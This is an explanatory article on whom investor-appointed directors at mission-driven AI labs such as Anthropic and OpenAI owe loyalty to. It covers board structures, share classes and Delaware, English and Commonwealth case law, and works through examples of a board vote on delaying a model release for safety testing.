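# Investor-Appointed Directors at Mission-Driven AI Labs: To Whom They Owe Loyalty

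## Who chooses the directors of an AI lab

An investor-appointed director is a member of a company's board chosen by a particular investor or group of investors. Venture funds that put a large sum into a young company often ask for a board seat in exchange. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each taken many billions of dollars from investors who want a return. Each has also written a public purpose, or mission, into its charter (the document that creates a corporation and fixes its basic rules). Anthropic's mission is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. At companies like these, it is harder to say to whom an investor-appointed director owes loyalty when the investor's financial interests conflict with the mission.

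The person or body that chooses a director is the appointor, and the person chosen is an appointed director, whom lawyers also call a nominee or designee. An appointor can be an investor, a donor, a foundation or a trust. A foundation now holds most of the power to appoint directors at OpenAI, and a trust holds most of it at Anthropic.

### What a board decides and who elects it

Both labs are Delaware corporations, in which the board runs the business or supervises the executives who do. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large financings and mergers, and issues new stock. At an AI lab, it can also decide whether to release a particular model, an example Anthropic gave in 2023 when it introduced its governance structure.

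Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests before their own and any third party's. A director who votes for a supply contract because she owns the supplier has a loyalty problem. Directors also owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. Approving a merger without reading the terms is a problem of care, even if the director stands to gain nothing.

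Stockholders elect the directors, usually once a year, and can remove them. As Anthropic pointed out, only stockholders can sue directors who fail in their duties, and companies often pay directors in stock. These ordinary features of corporate governance push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests.

If every share had one vote, whoever held most of the shares would pick the whole board, but companies that raise venture money usually give some investors seats of their own. The charter can divide the stock into classes and reserve a seat for one of them. Suppose a lab has five directors, and its charter lets the holders of its Series A stock (the shares it sold in its first large funding round) elect one. A fund that owns 60% of the Series A fills that seat, even if the whole Series A is only 15% of the company, and the other stockholders cannot outvote it. The founders and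 other investors can also give the fund a seat by signing a voting agreement, in which each promises to vote for whomever the fund names. Unlike the charter, which binds every present and future stockholder, a voting agreement binds only those who sign it and usually ends when the company lists its shares.

Some investors get a board observer rather than a director. An observer has a contractual right to attend board meetings and receive board papers, but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024.

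Some AI labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Stockholders still elect the directors, and outsiders affected by the company's decisions have no vote. Some labs have a nonprofit parent, an organisation without owners that controls the for-profit company. The parent's directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and it can use its control to decide who sits on the company's board.

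### Anthropic's investor seat

Anthropic created a seat for its investors in 2023. That May, it raised $450 million in its Series C. Spark Capital, a venture firm, led the round, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures joined. Axios reported in *Anthropic raises $450M from Spark, Google, Salesforce* (2023) that the company was valued at just over $4 billion and that Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, had joined the board.

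When its Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, which it issued to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The amendment gave the Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, the power to elect a growing number of directors. It also created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill, so that, as Anthropic explained, investors' perspective would be directly represented.

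The wording affects who counts as Razavi's appointor. She was a partner at Spark, and reports tend to treat the seat as Spark's. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, for example, says Spark gained board representation through her. Anthropic, however, describes the seat as elected by all investors from the Series C onwards. Some of those investors were far larger than Spark, and later rounds raised $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion, so if votes were proportional to shares, Spark's portion of the vote must have become very small.

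In the early days, the investors and the Trust each had one seat on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in late 2023 that the Trust then elected one of the five directors (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). By May 2025 the five were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Razavi; Jay Kreps, who ran the software firm Confluent; and Reed Hastings of Netflix, whom the Trust had just selected, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined later. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's appointees a majority.

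### The board after the stock-market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its registration statement for the sale, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October (accession number 0001628280-26-067168), set out five classes of common stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and Financial Express give matching descriptions of the classes.

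| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters, including every board seat outside the Trust's control |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
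| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

With Class F, the founders' candidate for a seat would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public stockholder voted against the candidate. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the single Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company.

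A draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, allotted the seven board seats. The Trust would elect four directors. Class F and Class A, voting together, would elect the two Amodeis and one person whom the draft did not yet name, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The unnamed person was almost certainly Razavi, the only director on Anthropic's own list besides the Amodeis and the Trust's four (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan). She was still a director after the first day of trading, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic's US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital's playbook* described her as the only investor on the board.

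Before the listing, Anthropic's investors elected a director of their own. That director stayed on the board, but on the reported terms the investors no longer have a seat to fill, because the founders' votes decide every seat that the Trust does not fill. Spark may have some contractual say over nominations. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits, and contracts like these often include nomination rights. Any such right would depend on the founders' votes, because the investors do not have enough votes to elect a director themselves.

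So Razavi is probably no longer an appointed director in the strict sense, meaning one whom an investor can vote in or out. That does not settle the question of her loyalty, because an appointor can also have a hold on a director through the director's job and income. The listing seems to have ended the investors' power over her seat, but it did not change her position at Spark. Spark put $777 million into Anthropic, and shortly before the listing Private Equity International, in *Spark Capital poised to see about 12x return on $777m Anthropic bet*, expected it to make about twelve times its money. That comes to roughly $9 billion, which is a very large sum for a venture firm but less than 1% of Anthropic's value.

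The division of work on the board also bears on how much one investor's partner can do. A Reuters report that KSL carried in October has Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, making up the committee on safety and risk, and Hastings serving as lead independent director. The Trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which frees it from some of the usual requirements on independence. Anthropic has used that freedom to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations. The Trust's power has a limit too. It can replace the directors it elects, but under the powers in the prospectus it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit explained in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

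### Strategic backers without seats

A strategic backer is an investor that is also the lab's supplier, customer or competitor. Anthropic's two largest are Amazon and Google, which together held about 28.4% of the company at the listing, according to The Straits Times. They hold non-voting Class N stock, and neither has a director. The stock becomes Class A if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, who could then vote it. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought a further $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, according to the German report *Anthropic-IPO*.

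Anthropic also seems to have deliberately kept venture firms' stakes small. Newcomer found in *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* that no venture firm held more than 2%, and one of its sources said Anthropic had told investors it wanted to stop any of them from gaining outsized control. By the time of the listing, Lightspeed Venture Partners held slightly more than 2%, according to two people who spoke to The Straits Times.

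The strategic backers still have power over the lab. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services in ten years. Google has committed up to $40 billion and supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A backer with such a contract can press a lab to grow quickly without relying on anyone on the board, and directors' duties do not apply to that pressure.

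OpenAI's history shows how strong such pressure can be. In November 2023 its board, whose members then had no duty to increase profits for investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, had no director on that board. Five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, Altman was chief executive again and two of the directors who had voted him out had resigned, as Time recounts in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

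### OpenAI's two boards

Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. An investor may suggest or object to a candidate, but under such a rule it has no right to fill a seat, however many shares it owns.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company share members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing that could come in 2027. No OpenAI investor has the right to fill their seats.

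Taylor, Vélez and Vince are all dual fiduciaries, meaning that each owes loyalty to two organisations whose interests may diverge. Most of the time the Foundation and the company presumably have the same interests. Their interests would conflict if the company wished to issue stock that diluted the Foundation's holding, or to release a product that the Foundation considered harmful, and the same people would then be acting for both sides.

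### Where divided loyalty remains

The two labs' largest strategic backers have little or no formal representation on the labs' boards. Supply and financing contracts are a more likely source of any influence Amazon or Microsoft has over a lab than board seats. The problem of investor-appointed directors still exists, but it is narrower than the size of the investments suggests.

The question of loyalty remains wherever investors elect a director. Anthropic in 2023 is a typical example of a smaller lab. It was worth about $4 billion, one venture firm led its funding round, and a partner at that firm sat on its five-member board. A private lab at that stage has no public stockholders and may have no trust that chooses a majority of the board, so a single investor's director can have much more influence than Razavi has today with one vote in seven.

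The question of loyalty also remains when someone holds two positions at once, whoever elected them. Razavi is one case, and the people who sit on both OpenAI boards are another. Trust appointees who run other businesses could become a third. If Novartis were negotiating a large contract with Anthropic, for example, Narasimhan would be employed by one party and a director of the other. Board observers raise a different problem because they hear what directors hear but don't vote.

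Suppose a lab has finished a powerful new model, and its safety staff want three more months of tests, but a rival is about to launch. One director is a partner in a fund that would gain from an early release because it hopes to sell its shares that year.

One answer is that the director owes loyalty to the fund that appointed her. The investors paid for a voice on the board, and Anthropic said it created the seat to represent their perspective. On this view, she may vote for release because the fund wants it.

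Another view is that a director appointed by a fund owes loyalty to the company, no matter who chose her. She would then have to consider how an early release would affect the lab's revenue, reputation and exposure to lawsuits, and disregard the fund's timetable.

On the remaining view, the director owes loyalty to the mission. The lab told the public, its staff and its investors that it existed to benefit humanity, and a director who accepts a seat also accepts that purpose. If the tests might reveal a serious danger, she should vote to wait, even if waiting does the company some harm. This view is weak on enforcement. As Anthropic conceded in 2023, the public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public.

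## To whom an appointed director owes loyalty

In Delaware, an appointed director owes loyalty to the company, as every other director does. The fund, founder or trust that chose her has no special claim on her vote. If its interests diverge from the company's, she must put the company's first.

American lawyers often call an appointed director a constituency director. *The Constituency Director* (Hinsey, 2008) gives several examples: parent-company executives who sit on a subsidiary's board, union representatives seated under a collective bargaining agreement, and venture capitalists who stay on a board after the company goes public. Razavi at Anthropic resembles the venture capitalists. The label describes how these directors got their seats and does not reduce their duty or change whom they owe it to.

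### The rule in Delaware

The Delaware courts restated the rule at length in April 2026, in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*. Footprint had sold Class A preferred stock, whose holders would be paid before ordinary stockholders if someone bought the company. An agreement among the investors provided for a Class A director. In 2023 three funds led a $500 million financing that moved the Class A holders nearly to last in the order of payment. If investors had then cashed out with Footprint valued at $1.2 billion, the Class A holders would have received 4% of their money, while every other class would have recovered all of its own.

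The Class A holders sued. They conceded that the agreement did not specify whom the Class A director served, but argued that it contained two implied terms requiring him to act in their best interests and to vote against any transaction that harmed them.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected this claim before trial. He found no gap in the agreement for an implied term to fill, because the parties knew or could have known when they signed it that a Delaware director serves the company and its stockholders as a whole, whichever class elects him. By "as a whole," Laster meant all stockholders together, without regard to the special rights attached to anyone's shares.

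Laster added that the parties would not have agreed to such a term if someone had proposed it, because it would have given the director competing obligations. He compared such a director to those in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case, who had signed a merger agreement without a right to withdraw. If a better offer had come along, their duty to stockholders might have required them to break the agreement, and the company would still have been liable for the breach. A director with a contract to serve the Class A holders and a legal duty to serve everyone would be in the same position whenever the two groups' interests diverged. The plaintiffs replied that it was absurd to imagine the Class A director serving anyone but them. Laster thought that if they had really expected the director to serve only them, the expectation was unreasonable.

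This was a trial court's ruling, and Laster cited an article he had co-written in 2015 as one of his authorities. But he also relied on a line of Delaware decisions going back to 1987, including one from the state's Supreme Court, so the rule does not rest on his opinion alone.

The rule also helped the Class A holders, because the directors whom the investing funds had placed on Footprint's board owed Class A holders the same loyalty they owed every other stockholder. The Class A holders could not have a director of their own, but they could complain that other investors' directors had acted as if they owed loyalty only to those investors. In May 2026 the same court applied its strictest test, entire fairness, to the financing because five of the ten directors had conflicts, according to Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

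### Weinberger v. UOP

The best-known Delaware case on divided loyalty is *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1983. It concerned two men who each sat on one company's board and worked for another. Justice Moore's opinion describes how they came to hold both positions.

The Signal Companies, a diversified technology group, sold a subsidiary for $420 million in 1974 and wanted to invest the money. In 1975 it bought 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company whose customers included oil refiners. It paid $21 a share for stock that had been trading at a little under $14. Signal chose six of UOP's thirteen directors. Five of the six were Signal's own directors or employees. Signal later made one of its executives UOP's chief executive, with a seat on the board.

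In early 1978 Signal still had spare cash and considered buying the rest of UOP. Two Signal executives who were also UOP directors, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, used UOP's information to study the purchase. They concluded that the remaining 49.5% would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share, and Signal offered $21.

Quimbee's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*, a summary for law students, reports that Arledge and Chitiea projected a return of 15.7% a year if Signal paid $21 a share and 15.5% if it paid $24. The higher price would have lowered Signal's projected return by only 0.2 percentage points, but UOP's other stockholders, who held roughly 5.7 million shares, would have received about $17 million more.

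Signal's senior managers saw the study, but it was not shared with UOP's independent directors or minority stockholders, who would have learned from it that Signal was willing to pay more. A majority of the minority shares voted for the merger at $21, and the trial judge held that the price was fair. The Supreme Court reversed his decision, holding that the stockholders had voted without information they needed and that withholding it breached fiduciary duty (the duty of a person who manages something on others' behalf). Arledge and Chitiea had owed UOP complete loyalty even though Signal employed them, and the court refused to accept a weaker duty for people who sit on two boards.

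The decision does not bar directors from working for a large stockholder. If Signal employees with no connection to UOP's board had written the study from public figures, the minority would have had a much weaker complaint. Arledge and Chitiea did wrong by using what they knew as UOP's directors to help UOP's opponent in a negotiation. An AI lab's board would face a similar situation if one of its directors worked for a cloud company that wanted to buy the lab or renegotiate a supply contract with it. Most board votes are less clear-cut, because the company is not negotiating with the appointor.

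### English and Commonwealth law

English judges reached the same rule separately. In one of their main cases, *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (House of Lords, 1958), a cooperative society wanted to enter the rayon trade, which then required a government licence. It needed experienced people to get the licence, so it formed a company with two of them, Meyer and Lucas. The society took just over half the shares and appointed three of its own directors to the company's five-member board. Once licensing ended, the society no longer needed its partners. It withheld the cloth it had been supplying to the company and did the business itself, and the company's shares lost most of their value.

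The society's three appointees knew what was happening and did nothing to protect the company. Lord Denning said they had probably believed, mistakenly, that their first duty was to the society. The three could serve both the society and the company while the two had the same interests. Once those interests conflicted, the appointees were in an impossible position, and keeping quiet did not resolve it. The society had to pay for its appointees' failure, because the court ordered it to buy Meyer's and Lucas's shares at a fair price under a statute that protected minority shareholders from oppression.

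Denning returned to the subject in *Boulting v Association of Cinematograph, Television and Allied Technicians* (1963). He saw nothing wrong with an investor nominating a director, provided the director remained free to use his own best judgment for the company. He considered an agreement to follow the investor's instructions unlawful. Lawyers often quote the passage, but it has less authority than this suggests, because Denning dissented and the case was about whether two film-makers who ran their own company could belong to a trade union.

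The Court of Appeal was firmer in *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), a dispute over the company behind a Welsh rugby club. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton held that a director does not owe a duty to a shareholder merely because that shareholder nominated her. She may owe the shareholder a duty for another reason, such as being its employee, but that duty cannot reduce what she owes the company when she acts as its director. He also accepted that she may take the shareholder's interests into account, as long as she genuinely believes that her decision is best for the company.

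Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 put directors' duty of independent judgment into statute, with two exceptions. A director may act under an agreement that the company itself has made and that limits its directors' future discretion, and she may act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. In both cases, section 172 still requires her to promote the success of the company for its members as a whole. A company can therefore let an investor's appointee defer to the investor on some matters without making her the investor's agent.

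Canadian law is similar. Davies' *Governance Insights 2025* (2025) advises that a nominee must exercise independent judgment in all circumstances and put the corporation's interests ahead of those of the shareholder who nominated her.

New Zealand allows an exception in section 131(4) of its Companies Act 1993. A director may act in what she believes to be the best interests of a shareholder, even if this is not best for the company. This applies only if the company is carrying out a joint venture between its shareholders, the director is acting in connection with that venture, and the constitution expressly permits her to favour a shareholder. Two firms that set up a company to build a power station might want this rule, because each appoints its own people to the board and expects the other's people to bargain for their employer, and nobody else owns shares.

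An AI lab with thousands of employee stockholders, several venture funds and perhaps a public listing looks nothing like that, though a company that one lab and one cloud provider set up to run a data centre might resemble it.

### The argument for undivided loyalty

New Zealand's exception shows that the rule is a choice, and that a legislature could choose otherwise. The case for the rule has five steps:

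1. A director's vote puts other people's money at risk. If a lab's board wastes $1 billion, every stockholder bears part of the loss, including those who had no say in that director's election.
2. Someone who controls property on behalf of others must use it for their benefit.
3. The way a director got her seat does not change whose money she is risking.
4. When the company and the appointor want different things, a director cannot give both her full loyalty, so one of them must come first.
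5. The company must therefore come first.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The *Guilbeau* opinion relies heavily on the fourth, the argument about two masters. That argument shows only that a director needs to know whose interests have priority, and a rule that always put the appointor's interests first would also meet that need.

The conclusion therefore depends on the third step, which is persuasive as long as the other stockholders have not agreed to anything different. An engineer who took part of her pay in stock did not agree that a venture fund's partner could sacrifice the value of that stock to suit the fund. If every owner has agreed that each director may favour whoever appointed her, the third step is much less persuasive, because the people whose money is at risk have accepted that risk. This is why New Zealand's joint-venture rule makes sense, and why it does not extend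 to companies with scattered owners.

In practice, undivided loyalty also gives owners without a board seat some protection against owners with one. Suppose a lab has five directors, and three investors who together own 45% of it appoint one director each. Those three directors are a majority of the board, so if they vote as their appointors wish, they can approve a new stock issue that enriches the three investors at the expense of the owners of the other 55%. The Footprint plaintiffs alleged something close to this.

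### Whether a seat is worth having

One objection is that the rule makes the right to appoint a director pointless. A fund that pays for a board seat presumably expects something in return, and the law bars the director from giving the fund what it most wants.

Company law in many countries allows or even requires particular groups to choose directors, but also requires those directors to disregard who chose them. Gelter and Helleringer (2015), in *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed?*, called this almost hypocritical. In Germany, employees' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest firms, yet they formally have the same duty as the other members. Gelter and Helleringer cited behavioural research suggesting that directors will tend to favour whoever appointed them, partly because an appointor can decline to reappoint them.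 They thought the contradiction survives only because the law never defines the company's interest precisely. It mostly lists things that directors must not do and leaves the board to work out the company's aims.

According to a Boston-area practitioner in the New England Biz Law Update (2017), courts enforce the duty of loyalty less strictly in practice than they state it, because everyone knows that appointed directors work for their investors and businesses need the investors' money. The evidence offered is that stockholders rarely sue such directors successfully, but that could equally be because the investor and the company usually want the same thing. As Davies explains, a person who owes loyalty to both a fund and a company has no conflict until the two have different interests.

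Sepe (2013), in *Intruders in the Boardroom*, argued that undivided loyalty to common stockholders is out of date now that so many directors represent creditors, preferred stockholders and other investors. He proposed that the law keep this duty as the default but let a company opt out by appointing constituency directors, who could then use their power solely for their sponsors' benefit. This might work well among investors with good lawyers, since each could demand a lower price in exchange for the risk. But it would leave people who did not negotiate exposed, such as employees who hold shares.

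Veasey, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, and Di Guglielmo (2008) concluded in *How many masters can a director serve?* that the existing standards were flexible enough to handle the competing demands on constituency directors while protecting everyone else with an interest in the company.

Most of these criticisms concern how appointed directors behave in practice rather than what the rule requires of them. If directors do favour their appointors, that could be a reason either to relax the duty, as Sepe wanted, or to enforce it more strictly.

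A board seat still has value to a fund even though the director owes loyalty to the company. The director understands the fund's concerns, hears about trouble early and can argue with management before a decision. The fund can also protect itself without relying on its director. It can vote its shares in its own interest, because an ordinary stockholder, unlike a director, owes the company no loyalty. It can also bargain for a contractual veto over the issuing of new stock or a sale of the company.

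Footprint's financing shows that a veto can protect investors much more than a director can. According to the complaint, the company needed the consent of the Koch family, also investors, which they gave after one of the funds agreed to buy their shares. The Class A holders, who had a director but no express veto, lost almost everything. They asked the court to imply a veto for them, and it refused.

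### Perspective and mandate

The usual defence of appointed directors, which builds on this, is that a director may bring her appointor's perspective to the board but may not carry out the appointor's instructions. The Good Governance Institute's *Nominee directors* describes the role this way in British public bodies, where a tenant on a housing association's board contributes what tenants know but must still use independent judgment. Anthropic seems to have had the same idea in mind when it created its investor seat.

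The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes. A venture partner who tells the board that no one will fund another round on the current terms is giving it useful information. If she promises her fund that she will vote for whatever it decides, she breaks her duty by making the promise, even if the fund chooses well.

In an April 2026 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the Market Basket board's dismissal of the supermarket chain's chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, during a family quarrel. His sisters had placed directors on the board, and the court heard that he regarded those directors as his sisters' agents. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, directors may consult stockholders and take their disputes into account, provided the directors sincerely believe they are serving the company.

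Two directors can hear the same request from the same investor and cast the same vote, yet only one of them may have been disloyal. The disloyal director is the one who would have voted differently if the investor had wanted the opposite. A court can sometimes find this out from emails or a sudden change of position, but often it cannot. The director may not know either, because people readily persuade themselves that what is good for their employer is good for everyone.

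### A vote on delaying a release

In one example, a cloud company supplies an AI lab with computing power and owns 15% of the lab, and one of the company's employees sits on the lab's board. The board must again choose between releasing a new model now and waiting for more safety tests.

The delay would cost the lab $1 billion and the supplier $2 billion in profit on cloud services. It would also reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the lab $150 billion and people outside the lab $500 billion, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $1.5 billion to the lab and $5 billion to outsiders.

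| | Cost of the delay | Expected benefit of the delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $1bn | $1.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| The supplier | $2bn in cloud profit | $0.075bn (15% of the lab's $0.5bn) | −$1.925bn |
| Outsiders | None | $5bn | +$5bn |

If the director owes loyalty to the supplier, she should vote to release the model now. If she owes it to the lab, she should vote for the delay, which leaves the lab $0.5 billion better off on average. If she owes it to a mission of benefiting humanity, she should also vote for the delay, which is worth $3.5 billion to everyone together after subtracting the supplier's $2 billion loss.

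Legally, the director should favour delay. Her job does not change this because, as Stanley Burnton explained in *Hawkes v Cuddy*, whatever she owes her employer cannot reduce her duty to the lab. She may have to recuse herself from the vote, but if she does vote, she must not take the supplier's $2 billion into account.

On these figures, a larger stake in the lab would not remove the supplier's conflict, which comes from the cloud contract. Even if the supplier owned the whole lab, it would gain $0.5 billion from the delay but lose $2 billion in cloud profit, so it would still prefer to release.

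Loyalty to the company and loyalty to the mission lead to the same decision here only because the tests are so effective. If the tests reduced the risk from 2% to only 1.5%, the lab's expected benefit would fall to $0.75 billion, less than the $1 billion cost of the delay, while outsiders would still gain an expected $2.5 billion.

| Loyalty to | Risk falls from 2% to 1% | Risk falls from 2% to 1.5% |
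|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Release | Release |
| The lab | Delay | Release |
| The mission | Delay | Delay |

In the second case, a loyal director of an ordinary corporation would vote to release the model. Under Delaware's 2013 *Trados* decision, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders. The outsiders' $500 billion in losses therefore counts only to the extent that it hurts the lab through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, and the $150 billion already includes those effects. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the rest of the outsiders' losses.

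Many stockholders own shares in hundreds of companies, so harm to the wider economy harms them too. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 Delaware case about Meta, a stockholder argued that directors should therefore consider how their decisions affect the economy as a whole. The court dismissed his claim and held that directors should aim to increase the value of their own company. A lab's directors don't have to consider how much of the $500 billion would fall on their stockholders' other investments.

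The director's decision also depends on the lab's value, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A lab worth $60 billion would lose at most $60 billion in an accident, however much damage the accident did. Removing one percentage point of risk would then be worth $0.6 billion to the lab, while the delay would still cost $1 billion. The break-even value is $100 billion. Below it, a director loyal to the company should release the model even in the first case, where outsiders gain $5 billion from waiting. Undivided loyalty stops an appointor from using a lab for its own ends, but it protects the public only when the lab itself would lose enough in an accident to justify waiting.

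These calculations assume that everyone agrees on the odds. In a real boardroom, nobody would know whether three months of tests would reduce the risk by one percentage point or by half of one. At the lab's original size, the delay saves more than it costs if the tests reduce the risk by more than two-thirds of a percentage point. The supplier's employee could vote for her employer's benefit without saying so, by arguing that the safety staff are too optimistic about their tests and that the reduction would be 0.6 points. On her estimate, the delay costs the lab $0.1 billion more than it saves, so a loyal director should vote to release.

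She might be right. Someone who works for a cloud company may know a good deal about how systems fail, and a board wants that kind of perspective from an appointed director. She might also have reached 0.6 because her employer stood to lose $2 billion. The other directors would hear the same argument in either case, and if she honestly believed it, she would have kept within the rule in *Hawkes v Cuddy*. The distinction between perspective and mandate therefore works well against open instructions but poorly against a biased estimate. At an AI lab, the votes that matter most to the public are likely to depend on estimates like this one.

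## When a conflict disqualifies an appointed director

Delaware courts start with a director's circumstances rather than her reasoning. A judge can tell that the director works for the supplier, but not whether she settled on 0.6 percentage points because of the evidence or because of her employer's profits. If a director's circumstances give her a strong enough reason to favour someone else, the courts do not count her as disinterested, even if she reached her view honestly.

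### What a conflict of interest is

The philosopher Michael Davis held that a person has a conflict of interest when someone relies on her to exercise judgment for them and she has an interest that tends to make her judgment less reliable than it would normally be. He counted friendship and loyalty as interests, as well as money. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a similar definition in a 1993 article for doctors and medical researchers. He took a doctor's primary interest to be the patient's health. He saw nothing wrong with a doctor wanting an income, but thought she had a conflict when a secondary interest like this tended to have too much influence on her judgment about the patient's health.

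Both definitions describe a person's situation, so a director can have a conflict of interest and still vote well. Thompson thought rules should address the situation because outsiders can rarely tell what someone's motive was. He also considered a conflict more serious if the secondary interest was larger, or if a distorted decision could do more harm. By this standard, a fund partner who votes on releasing a risky model has a worse conflict than one who votes on renting an office from her fund, even if the fund would gain the same amount from either vote.

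A director can face a conflict between two duties even when she has nothing to gain personally. Suppose she sat on the boards of both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, and the company wanted to issue stock that diluted the Foundation's holding. If the best decision for the company were a bad one for the Foundation, she would fail one of them however good her judgment was. A director with a conflict of interest, by contrast, can still do her duty if her judgment is good enough. Section 175 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 covers both kinds of conflict, and Delaware courts also treat a director with two opposed duties as conflicted.

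Bias is a tendency to judge in a particular direction, and a director can have it without having a conflict. A director who spent her career in aviation, for example, may overrate the kind of testing that worked there. Directors can also disagree honestly without bias or a conflict. Two directors with no stake in the supplier could read the same test results and estimate the reduction in risk at 0.6 points and 1.0 points. The board should hear both. If the board treated disagreement as evidence of a conflict, a majority could exclude any director who opposed it.

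### Who counts as disinterested in Delaware

Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, applied Delaware's tests to a whole board, one director at a time. A director can fail them in several ways:

- She has a material stake. She stands to receive a financial benefit that the stockholders do not share, and it is large enough, given her own wealth, that it would probably influence her.
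- She is a dual fiduciary, and the two organisations to which she owes loyalty want different things. She need not gain anything herself. This is the rule from *Weinberger*.
- She depends on someone who has a stake. That person may employ her, or may have given her so much past business that she feels obliged to return the favour. Laster's word for this feeling was "owingness".

The tests apply to each decision separately, so a director can be disinterested on one agenda item and conflicted on the next.

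Being chosen by an investor does not by itself meet any of these tests. If a cloud company fills its seat on a lab's board with a retired engineer who has never worked for it and expects nothing from it, the engineer would probably count as disinterested even in a vote on the company's own contract. A partner in a venture fund would not count as disinterested in any vote where the fund and the lab had different interests, because she also owes the fund loyalty. Razavi, a partner at Spark, is in this position at Anthropic.

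### What a conflict changes in court

When a stockholder sues over a board's decision, the judge has to decide how closely to examine it. Under the usual standard, the business judgment rule, she leaves the decision alone if it was a rational way of pursuing the company's aims. A tougher standard, enhanced scrutiny, applies when a board resists a takeover or sells the company. The directors must then show that their motives were proper and their actions reasonable. Under the toughest standard, entire fairness, the directors must prove that they dealt fairly with the stockholders and that the price was fair. An honest belief that the price was fair is not enough.

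To get entire fairness review because directors had conflicts, a stockholder must normally prove that the board lacked a majority of disinterested, independent directors. The business judgment rule therefore usually still applies when only one of seven directors has a conflict. But in *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1995), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a board can lose the rule's protection because of a single conflicted director if she dominates the board or hides an interest that a reasonable colleague would have considered significant.

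A conflict also affects whether a director must pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to release directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, a protection lawyers call exculpation. The legislature introduced it in 1986, the year after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* held directors liable for approving a merger too hastily. A charter cannot release a director from paying damages for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

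Suppose a lab's board approves a five-year cloud contract without comparing prices, and the lab overpays by $300 million. One director, a professor with no ties to the supplier, only skimmed the papers. Another works for the supplier and knew the price was too high. Both voted yes. If the lab's charter includes the usual release from liability, the professor owes nothing even if a court finds her grossly negligent, but the supplier's employee could still owe the full $300 million.

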